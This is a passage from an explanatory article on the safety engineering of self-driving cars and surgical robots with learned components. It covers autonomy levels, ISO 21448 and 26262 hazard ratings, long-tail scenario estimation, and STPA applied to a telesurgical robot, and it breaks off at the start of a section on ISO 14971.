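# Safety engineering of self-driving cars and surgical robots with learned components

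## Learned software in cars and surgical robots, and what safety means

Self-driving cars and surgical robots are cyber-physical systems, machines that use computation to sense and move physical things in real time. Engineers once wrote all the rules for these machines by hand, but many of the machines now contain a learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component may pick out a pedestrian in a camera image or choose the path of a needle through tissue. Safety engineers work out how the machine could injure someone, try to make such injuries rarer or less severe, and gather evidence that they have done so.

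Self-driving cars are far more autonomous than most surgical robots. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a fleet that has covered more than 200 million miles with no human driving. Surgeons still steer most surgical robots by hand, so surgery has no comparable record, and nearly all the evidence about learned components in service comes from self-driving cars.

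### A car approaches a pedestrian

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Each action changes the surroundings, which the sensors then measure again. A car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb goes through the loop repeatedly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one way to build this loop.

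The loop starts with raw measurements, none of which require learning. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies the shape of the scene. Cameras supply colour and writing, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a street sign. Radar supplies speed, and works through rain and fog that obscure a camera's view.

In the perception stage, a trained network that Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder merges the three sensor streams over time into a set of objects, in this case a pedestrian at a certain position, moving towards the road. It also passes on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than defined by engineers. A slower learned model, trained with Google's Gemini, handles scenes that require more general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane.

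Prediction and planning are learned too. One trained decoder estimates what the pedestrian might do next (wait, step out, turn back) and generates trajectories for the car. A good plan accounts for uncertainty about what lies ahead. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an object 100 metres away that the vision system cannot identify. The car should slow down and move closer to give the system a better chance of recognising it.

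Learned software handles every step from processing the sensor data to proposing a trajectory. Before the car follows that trajectory, a layer of software separate from the planner checks it against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, so it also contains learned parts. The control system then turns the trajectory into commands to the brakes, steering and throttle. Neither of Waymo's accounts specifies whether any of this last step is learned.

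Waymo rejects purely end-to-end driving, in which one network turns pixels into steering commands, because it says engineers can hardly tell how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo trains the parts of its own system together but keeps an explicit list of objects between input and output. If the car brakes late for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the list.

### A robot closes a wound

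The standard surgical robot works by teleoperation, as *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls. A computer translates the movements of hand, wrist and fingers into movements of miniature instruments inside the patient. The conversion uses geometry that an engineer can write down, for example shrinking a three-centimetre hand movement to one centimetre at the instrument's tip. The surgeon still interprets the situation and decides what to do, and no step needs a learned component.

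Learned software can be used in several parts of this arrangement, and the consequences of an error vary widely. Software that classifies a surgeon's motions to grade their skill doesn't move the robot, so its mistakes produce a wrong grade. Learned perception software can, for example, estimate the thickness of soft tissue from camera images and force readings, and an error there can mislead the surgeon or the software that plans the next movement.

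A robot with learned motion makes the stitch itself. It estimates where the edges of the wound are, plans a path for the needle and moves the instrument along it. The "surgical skill" is the mapping from the perceived state of the tissue to the movement. The robot learns this mapping from demonstrations by expert surgeons or from scores on its own attempts, and sometimes the scoring rule is learned too. Tissue shifts and deforms during the operation, so even a geometrically perfect plan needs tracking and correction as the needle goes in.

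Surgeons control most robotic surgery today. Familiar machines such as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci are teleoperated, meaning their instruments follow the surgeon's hands. Varshney and Alemzadeh report that when software automates part of a task, it does so under supervisory control, with a surgeon watching, while robots that stitch on their own are used mainly in experiments on tissue and animals. An injury in robotic surgery is therefore more likely to be evidence about instruments, conventional software and people than about learned components.

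### Who steps in, and how quickly

Both fields grade their machines by how much the human still does. The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a similar scale for surgery in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2017.

| Level | Car: what the system does | Car: who steps in | Surgical robot: what the system does | Surgical robot: who steps in |
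|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Driver drives throughout | Follows the surgeon's commands | Surgeon, in continuous control |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver, immediately | Guides or restricts the surgeon's movements | Surgeon, in continuous control |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver, immediately | Performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches | Surgeon, watching throughout |
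| 3 | All driving, under set conditions | A user who is ready to take over, after a request | Proposes strategies and carries out the approved one | Surgeon, by choosing or approving the strategy and then supervising |
| 4 | All driving under set conditions, including its own fallback | Nobody | Makes medical decisions | Supervising doctor |
| 5 | All driving, wherever a typical driver could manage | Nobody | Performs a whole operation | Nobody |

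The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. The term covers Level 3 and above. The levels are based on the roles that the designer intended, so a person using a Level 1 system is still the driver even if they stop watching the road.

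The scales differ most in how they treat time. At Level 2 the driver may get no warning, and at 50 kilometres an hour the car covers about 14 metres in each second the driver takes to notice a problem. At Level 3 the system must request a takeover early enough for the user to respond. SAE International asks for "sufficient time", while UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 cars, requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins its own stopping manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. A Level 4 car performs the fallback itself and reaches what the SAE standard calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

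The surgical scale has no timed request of this kind. A supervising surgeon has to intervene before the needle reaches something it should not touch. Stopping is also a weaker remedy than on the road, since a robot that freezes halfway through a stitch leaves the wound open. Varshney and Alemzadeh list restarting the system, converting to a non-robotic technique and postponing the procedure as fallbacks, and each of them needs a surgical team at hand.

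### Harm, hazard, risk and uncertainty

Harm is an unwanted outcome severe enough to count as a safety matter. A pedestrian's broken leg and a needle hole in the bowel are both harm. A jerky stop or a stitch that the surgeon has to redo would normally not be severe enough.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that does not slow down properly. On an empty road, this causes no harm. Near a pedestrian, it becomes a hazardous event, which leads to injury unless something brings it under control. A surgical instrument that drifts without a command is also a hazard because it can injure the patient when it is beside an artery, even though it does no harm in open space.

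Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose a car's perception system loses track of a pedestrian in its path once in 100,000 encounters, and that nine times out of ten the pedestrian jumps back or emergency braking stops the car in time. The chance of a collision is then one in a million per encounter, and the risk also depends on the speed at impact. In surgery, a one-in-a-thousand chance of nicking a small vessel that the surgeon can seal in a minute is a much smaller risk than the same chance of opening a major artery.

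Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. A company that opens a self-driving service in a new city does not know how often people there step out from behind trams. A robot that learned to stitch from experts' practice exercises has an unknown error rate on tissue scarred by earlier operations. Nobody can do the one-in-a-million calculation in these cases because one of its inputs is unknown.

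### Two definitions of safety

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that safety means more than low risk. In *Safe Design* (2006), he imagines a builder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson holds that a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway. The calculation may be wrong, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own possible error.

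Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, extended the argument to engineering practice in general. They collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. They found that much of this practice makes better sense when one separates risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. For example, a bridge that can carry twice its expected load is protected against heavy lorries, whose frequency engineers can estimate, and also against mistakes in the theory used to design it. On this account, safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes.

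Varshney and Alemzadeh brought the definition to machine learning, where it exposes a gap in the usual training method. Training looks for a function *h* that makes the average error on *m* examples small:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here *x* is an input such as an image, *y* is the correct answer, and *L* is the loss, which measures how far the output is from *y*. Minimising the average loss reduces risk in a statistical sense, provided that the examples resemble what the machine will encounter, which they may not. Even if they do, rare situations contribute few or no examples, so the function's output there depends on the form of the model and hardly at all on evidence. A low average also does little to protect an individual patient, who undergoes a single operation. Finally, *L* measures prediction error, not injury, so a loss that counts only mistakes gives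 the same penalty for missing a pedestrian as for missing a litter bin.

Their remedies fall into the four categories. Designers can insist on models that people can interpret, or optimise for the worst plausible conditions as well as for the average. They can let a model decline to answer and hand the case to a person, although when the response must come within milliseconds, only an automatic stop is quick enough. Procedural safeguards include opening the training data to outside audit. Letting a model decline has a weakness, which they acknowledge. A model usually declines when an input lies close to the boundary between two answers, but in regions with no training data the distance from that boundary means very little, so the model may be confident there without good reason.

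Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. An engineer can assign a probability in the scarred-tissue case, but it would rest on judgement. The distinction is still useful in engineering, because a reviewer would want to know this before letting that probability offset one based on millions of miles of driving.

The car industry instead defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Nolte and colleagues trace this definition through standards and European regulation. UN Regulation No. 157 and the matching EU rules treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, though neither text defines risk. A draft worldwide rule also took the competent and careful driver as its minimum, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation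 on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle forum had adopted the first global regulations.

Unlike Möller and Hansson's definition, the automotive definition gives regulators a threshold for approval. It also allows for some remaining risk. A car that crept past every parked van would be safer but of little use, and Nolte and colleagues stress that developers have to balance safety against mobility. The definition's weakness is that, read literally, it rates two cars with the same estimated injury rate as equally safe, even if one estimate comes from a hundred million miles of driving and the other from a short trial. Under Möller and Hansson's definition, the car with the longer record is safer because less is unknown about it. Regulators partly address this weakness by requiring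 evidence along with the estimate, which in effect brings uncertainty back into the assessment.

### A component specified by examples

Much of the uncertainty about learned components comes from the way engineers specify them. Ordinary software assurance starts from a written requirement, such as "when the driver presses the brake pedal, cut the throttle". Engineers trace the requirement to a design, to particular lines of code and to a test. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction, which makes it easy to spot code that serves no requirement or a requirement that no code implements.

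A pedestrian detector breaks the trail from requirement to software near its start. The requirement "detect pedestrians" is easy to write, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which is why developers train a network. They supply images in which people have drawn boxes around pedestrians, and training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the boxes. No group of weights corresponds to a clause of the requirement, so a reviewer could read every weight without learning whether the network detects children in raincoats.

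The training examples serve as the specification for a learned component. The National Academies conclude that such a specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples should get a response between theirs. The examples can also be wrong, as when an annotator fails to draw a box around an object, or they can teach an unintended rule. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, yet it met its specification because it matched its training data.

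This difficulty is greater in surgery. There is no agreed way to translate "stitch as an expert would" into instrument movements, so developers use recordings of experts instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that these recordings often show well-trained surgeons doing elementary exercises and may not represent the range of actions in a real procedure. If an expert seldom lets the needle slip, the recordings will contain few examples of how to recover when it does.

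Failures of this kind can happen even when everything works as built. Automotive engineers call the underlying limit a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or in the system's performance that causes hazardous behaviour. Engineers will not find it by looking for a faulty wire or a coding error.

Written requirements are still useful. McDermid and colleagues keep the established methods for the system as a whole and add testable requirements for the learned part, such as its performance, its robustness and the completeness and balance of its training data. A team might require that the detector miss no more than a stated share of pedestrians within 50 metres at night. Engineers can then trace the car's safety goal down to that figure. To check whether the detector meets it, they rely on measurements on samples, where they would once have inspected lines of code, and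 those measurements are only as good as the match between the samples and the street.

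## Why the possible outcomes cannot all be listed

Engineers would depend less on samples if they could write down everything a machine might do and check each entry. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that they cannot. Their argument concerns the outcome space, which is the set of all results that a system's actions could have in the world. It runs as follows:

1. A developer who wants to train a component for safety needs to know which of its outcomes count as harm and what they cost.
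2. For some learned software this is feasible. A program that advises on loans can only recommend approval or refusal, and people can judge what a mistake in either direction would cost.
3. A car or a surgical robot has so many possible outcomes that nobody could enumerate them, let alone put a cost on each.
4. Training examples run into the same obstacle, because even a large collection covers very little of such a space.
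5. People can still recognise accidents as costly. Analysis can start from accidents and work backwards without a complete list.

Varshney and Alemzadeh point to mining adverse event reports on surgical robots as a way to identify possible harms. But these reports cover past machines, and a new learned component could injure someone in a new way. They also note that surgical incidents often result from several factors together, such as a faulty instrument, something the surgeon did and the patient's medical history. A list of single causes would miss these combinations, which make the number of possible outcomes so large.

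### Counting the combinations

Suppose an engineer describes a street scene by ten factors, such as the light, the rain, the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, and allows each factor ten values. This gives 10¹⁰, or ten billion, different scenes. Checking one scene per second would take about 317 years.

Each of these ten billion scenes shows a single instant, but driving unfolds over time. If the pedestrian can walk on, stop or turn back at each of five moments, the encounter can develop in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and the total rises to about 2.4 trillion. A second pedestrian with the same choices raises it to roughly 590 trillion. For a stitch in soft tissue, ten factors such as thickness, stiffness, bleeding and needle angle also produce ten billion starting points, and the number of possible outcomes grows further because the tissue moves in response to the needle.

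Many combinations are impossible (heavy snow on a hot afternoon) or make no difference to safety, so the raw count exaggerates the difficulty. But even if an engineer could rule out 99.9% of the ten billion scenes, ten million would remain.

### Sorting outcomes into classes

A single entry, such as "the car hits a pedestrian", can cover a great many outcomes, and the car industry works with broad entries like this. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Engineers begin with scenarios described in plain words, such as a slower vehicle cutting in. They then give each scenario ranges of speed and distance, and much later draw single values from those ranges for simulation.

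BMW's engineers keep the early list short by including only the factors that affect the consequences of a hazardous behaviour. Rain makes late braking more likely, but in their analysis it does not change what happens once the car has braked too late, so they leave it out at this stage. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) instead groups scenarios into families by combining 21 driving behaviours with operating conditions, and gives each family pass/fail criteria.

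Grouping outcomes answers the strongest version of the argument that they cannot all be listed. Engineers can assign a level of harm to a class of outcomes even if they cannot do so for every outcome in it, and starting an analysis from accidents is one way to group outcomes. But a short list of classes can still be incomplete. Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that is guaranteed to find every hazard scenario, even for a system used only in traffic jams.

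Grouping also loses the differences within a class. Suppose half of all cut-ins happen at low speed and half at high speed. At low speed the car brakes late in 0.1% of cases, and 2% of those cases injure someone. At high speed it brakes late in 1.9% of cases, and 50% of those injure someone. An engineer who treats cut-ins as one class would use the averages, 1% and 26%, and predict 26 injuries per 10,000 cut-ins. The true figure is about 48, because the car brakes late more often at high speed, when late braking is also more likely to injure someone.

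Werling and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend either cautious estimates or a split into sub-scenarios, but splitting makes the list longer again. Engineers also have to include rain again when they estimate how often the car will brake late. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation* (2020) describes the result as a "parameter space explosion", in which each cluster of similar scenarios still has many dimensions to test.

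### What an average loss hides

Training cannot make up for an incomplete list, because it minimises only the average loss, called the empirical risk R_emp. Suppose engineers test two pedestrian detectors on 100,000 images and count every mistake as a loss of 1. Detector A makes 500 mistakes, each time labelling a litter bin on the pavement as a person. Detector B makes 400 mistakes, but in 50 of them it misses a pedestrian in the car's path. The empirical risk is 0.005 for A and 0.004 for B, so B looks better by this measure.

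Weighting the losses would correct this ranking. If a missed pedestrian in the car's path counts 1,000 times as much as any other mistake, B's score rises to about 0.5, a hundred times worse than A's. But choosing the weight requires knowing how much harm the outcome would cause. Weighting also doesn't help with a situation that appears in none of the images, because it adds nothing to the average however large its weight.

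Averages can mislead in the same way when the output is a path for the car to follow. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines learned driving models with noisy sensor input and sorts their errors into six bands of severity. Two kinds of noise can produce the same average error but different risks if one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones. The paper therefore proposes testing, for each scenario, whether the noise and the share of severe failures each stay within a limit. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them, so using one limit for every scenario can also make engineers too cautious.

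### The long tail

A few kinds of situation, such as following another car, make up most of driving. The rest is the long tail, a very large number of kinds that are each rare but may be common when taken together. If 10,000 kinds of odd situation each occur once in ten million miles, a car will meet one of them about every thousand miles. A team that finds and fixes a hundred of these kinds has dealt with only 1% of such encounters.

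Developers build collections of test cases to cover rare situations. *Ozone* (2026), for example, presents a library of 125 simulated cases based on 14 categories of road hazard, including misleading signs and badly worn lane markings. Software agents combined these hazards with twilight glare, dense fog or a pedestrian stepping out from a blind spot. Developers can use such cases to find weaknesses, but not to measure how many rare situations remain untested.

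Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, try to measure the untested part. Their blind-spot mass *B* is the probability that a situation met in service belongs to a type with fewer than some chosen number of examples in the data. Overall accuracy is then

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered types + B × accuracy on poorly covered types

If *B* is 2%, a component that is right 99.5% of the time on well-covered types and 60% of the time on the others is still right 98.7% of the time overall. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have little reason to suspect its low accuracy on the others.

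Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in records of 275 hospital admissions. This is weak evidence about cars and surgical robots, because neither dataset involves them and the result depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the data into types. In one of the motion datasets, 14 activities became 78 types once the researchers also separated them by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, and the 95% figure came from an even finer division. Coarse types have the opposite problem of making the blind spots look smaller than they are.

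### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) is a car industry standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, from functional insufficiencies, which its introduction links to machine learning in particular. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug.

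The standard is organised around scenarios, which describe sequences of scenes and events. A triggering condition is a circumstance in a scenario that turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake.

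Developers divide scenarios into four areas according to whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The goals for Areas 1 and 4 in this table come from the standard's predecessor, a provisional specification (ISO, 2019).

| Area | Example | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: known, not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses at a well-lit junction | Preserve safe behaviour and enlarge the area |
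| 2: known, hazardous | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera | Evaluate the risk, then improve the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| 3: unknown, hazardous | The detector would miss a carnival costume that nobody has thought to test | Search for such scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4: unknown, not hazardous | The detector would recognise another untested costume | Nothing specific |

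When testers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that under the standard, an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A hundred scenarios that end in a scraped bumper may matter less than one that ends in a death, so developers also have to consider how severe each scenario is and how often it occurs.

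Developers can evaluate known hazardous scenarios directly, but unknown ones require statistical testing over a representative range of conditions. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list exploration of real roads and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods. They reviewed ways to shorten such tests, which can require impractical distances, and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. The 2022 edition also requires developers to set up monitoring before release, so that they can revise the risk estimate if customers' cars encounter something new.

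A long tail of rare scenarios makes Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, especially hard to shrink. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of these hazardous scenarios may cost more than any developer can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

The boundaries between the areas are also less firm than they appear in the table. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although sorting scenarios into the areas depends on that term. The sorting also requires a rule for what counts as "known". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of scenario generation methods, counts a scenario as known if it comes from real observations, an existing database or an expert's design. The review generally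 places unknown scenarios in both the hazardous and the non-hazardous group, because nobody yet knows how the system would behave in them.

Nobody can therefore point to a particular scenario in Area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to generate simulated layouts for a navigation system, and assigns a layout to Area 3 when the system breaches a safety boundary in it. Strictly, the layout belongs in Area 2 once the breach has been seen. Developers can describe Area 3 only in terms of frequency, and Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to break down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. The standard may change, as ISO began work on a draft of a second edition in July 2026.

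ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its four scenario areas would also suit a stitching robot. For example, smoke from a cauterising tool blocking the camera's view would be a known hazardous scenario. A surgical developer has far fewer operations to learn from than a car company has journeys, so it has far fewer chances to discover unknown hazardous scenarios.

### Estimating the chance of something new

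Although nobody can count the unknown scenarios, a log of past encounters can indicate how often a machine will meet one. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the types that have appeared exactly once:

P(next encounter is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

The chance that the next observation is of a new type is about N₁ / N, where N₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the total number of observations. Suppose a car has logged 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and 40 types appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%. At 250 encounters a day, the car would at first meet roughly one new type a day.

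This works because an encounter taken at random from the log can stand in for the next one. It is new to the rest of the log only if its type appeared once, which is true of 40 encounters in 10,000. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of types still unseen. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, which applies the method to language, shows this algebraically. If there are N₀ unseen types, the method gives each a probability of N₁ / (N₀ × N). Adding these up gives N₁ / N, because the unknown N₀ cancels.

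The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Ten encounters outside the same school at closing time are not independent, and a log from a dry city does not predict how often new types will appear in snow. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) similarly notes that any measured failure rate depends on how often triggering conditions occur in service, and that nobody can fully describe their distribution for a task as complex as driving.

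The analyst must also define the types, and the estimate depends on the definition. Merging "person with umbrella" and "person with pram" into "person with a large object" can reduce N₁, and therefore the estimate, although nothing on the street has changed. Small samples are also a problem, because a surgical team that has seen one unusual type in 20 operations would base its estimate of 5% on a single event.

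Even a sound estimate does not measure severity, because it is calculated only from counts. The next new type might be a pedestrian in an odd hat or one lying in the road. The 0.4% covers Areas 3 and 4 together, so it is not the chance of a hazard or an injury. Pal and colleagues offer a version of blind-spot mass that weights the probability of each poorly covered type by its consequences, but to use it, an engineer would have to set weights for types that nobody has seen yet.

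## Hazard analysis before deployment

Engineers can analyse hazards before they have a machine to test by starting from the accidents they want to prevent. For example, a lorry could run into the back of a self-driving car that brakes hard for no reason. The braking could come from a software bug, a flipped bit in memory or a learned component that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Werling and colleagues set such causes aside at first, because a Level 3 car needs protection against unnecessary braking whatever causes it.

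### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers pair a faulty behaviour with a driving situation and give the pair three ratings. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list the classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
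|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Situation too rare to rate | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

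Exposure here means the probability of the driving situation, not of the fault. The ratings exclude the probability of the fault because the analysis is meant to determine how hard engineers must work to keep that probability low.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). If no rating is zero, the level depends on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", meaning ordinary development practice is enough. Higher levels require more rigorous design and testing methods.

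Suppose a car on a motorway brakes fully without cause. A lorry could hit it at speed, so severity is S3. Cars often have traffic behind them on motorways, so exposure is E4. If the driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator, and the driver behind usually has room to react, an engineer might choose C2. The total is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which gives ASIL C. The safety goal would then be to avoid needless hard braking, and the parts responsible for it would inherit ASIL C.

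With nobody at the controls, only the driver behind can prevent the collision. The engineer might now choose C3, which raises the total to 10 and the level to D. Abbaspour and colleagues likewise expect more automation to raise the level of some systems, because drivers will be less able to help.

### When no driver can step in

When a driver is present, engineers can also keep learned perception out of the most demanding safety requirements. In a lane-keeping example from Werling and colleagues, the driver cannot control a violent swerve even with both hands on the wheel, so this hazard requires ASIL D protection. A simple limit on steering force provides that protection without recognising objects. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so it is rated C1 and usually QM. In their example, one drift every 1,000 hours is acceptable, and road tests can check that rate.

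This division of labour fails at Level 3 and above, where perception has to notice the danger. In another of their examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane and the car ahead steers around it. Werling and colleagues rate this E2, C3 and S3, which gives ASIL B. They also calculate the risk directly:

injury rate = scenario rate × P(no reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

In this illustrative example, the scenario occurs once every 50 hours, a car that does not react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would cause 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 fatal crashes per hour, where each probability is conditional on the event before it. If the engineers allow this scenario one fatal crash per billion hours, the car may fail to react in only 5 of every 10 million encounters. The label "ASIL B" alone does not specify these values.

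These estimates can lead to three decisions. Engineers may accept a risk that is tiny even when the car does nothing, such as a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead. They may change the product, for example by dropping automatic lane changes that the planned sensors cannot make safe enough. Otherwise they write a safety requirement for the behaviour.

A function with a low integrity level can still be hazardous. ISO 26262 treats the intended function as safe and covers only departures from it, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. Abbaspour and colleagues applied both standards to a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Under ISO 26262, they rated its unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible. But the learned perception component could misclassify an unsuitable road as suitable, leading the feature to offer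 hands-free driving there. Under ISO 21448, they rated that hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, high enough to require a further assessment of the remaining risk.

### Four steps from losses to unsafe commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Nancy Leveson developed it for systems that can have accidents even when every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) cites the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because the leg sensors had produced a false landing signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

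The four steps work as follows for a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is an injured person, and the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, each describing the whole system. "Brake failure" does not belong here because it is a cause.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what commands each part and what information comes back. Here the planning software commands the brakes, and the sensors report the car's speed and surroundings.
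3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks when it could lead to a hazard, using the four kinds in the table below.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons. The detector may miss the pedestrian, so that the planner works from a picture of an empty road. The planner may also send the right command to brakes that do not respond.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Car: brake command | Surgical robot: movement command |
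|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking as a pedestrian steps out | The arm does not withdraw from tissue when the surgeon pulls back |
| Provided | Full braking on a clear motorway | The arm moves while the surgeon's foot is off the pedal |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking begins too late to avoid the pedestrian | The needle advances before the other instrument has gripped the tissue |
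| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release before the car has stopped | The needle keeps advancing after it has passed through the wound edge |

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe command provably complete. That claim applies only to the categories. An analyst can still overlook an unsafe command within a category, and a controller missing from the diagram is not analyzed at all. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to assume the worst case, so an unsafe command stays on the list even if the design has a safeguard against it.

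People count as controllers too. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes common problems to look for in an operator, such as late or unclear information, a mistaken idea of what the machine is doing, and faulty instructions. A surgeon supervising a stitching robot could be misled by any of these. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to systems with learned components.

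### STPA on a surgical robot

*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applies STPA to RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon steers from a console. The researchers reviewed almost 1,500 accident reports and the robot's specification, and defined three kinds of accident: patient death, patient injury and equipment damage. They then identified three hazards: the arms or instruments may move to the wrong place, at the wrong speed or at the wrong time; they may collide or come under unintended stress; or the robot may stop responding during an operation.

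One unsafe control action the team identified concerns the foot pedal. The robot should move only while the surgeon presses the pedal. The control software and a separate safety processor, which operates the brakes, each record whether the pedal is up or down and compare their records every millisecond. If the software has recorded "up" and the processor has recorded "down", a motor command can move an arm when it should be still. Possible causes include a faulty USB link, a missing input and an error in the control algorithm. The team used five kinds of unsafe action, adding commands that the robot receives but does not follow, which Leveson and Thomas consider in step 4 instead.

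The team then tested the scenarios by fault injection, deliberately corrupting values in the software while the robot ran. They simulated 45 scenarios with 2,146 injections in 13 software functions. Most injections had no visible effect, or crashed the system before it had logged the result. In six scenarios the safety mechanisms did not prevent the arms or instruments from moving in unintended ways. Some of these faults made the arms jump hard enough to break their cables, and each repair took almost an hour. Another 17 scenarios, involving faulty communication, mostly left the robot stuck or unresponsive. The safeguards worked in nine of 23 scenarios with corrupted console inputs or control calculations, where the software detected an unsafe motor command and the robot made an emergency stop.

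The most useful finding was a list of missing safeguards. The robot had no monitoring of its start-up movements or USB communication, and no hardware check for unsafe motor commands. In the version tested, the safety processor also received no feedback from the motors and brakes, although the robot's original specification had required it.

The study shows that STPA can direct testers to real weaknesses, but not that it does so better than other methods, because the team did not compare the results with those from faults chosen another way. The paper describes no learned component in RAVEN II. In a robot that plans its own stitches, a wrong plan would take the place of a wrong console input. A check on motor current might catch a violent jump, but it would not detect a smooth stitch in the wrong place.

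### Estimating risk for a medical device

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for their field. Like ISO 26262, it combines severity with probability, but it allows manufacturers to split the probability of harm in two:

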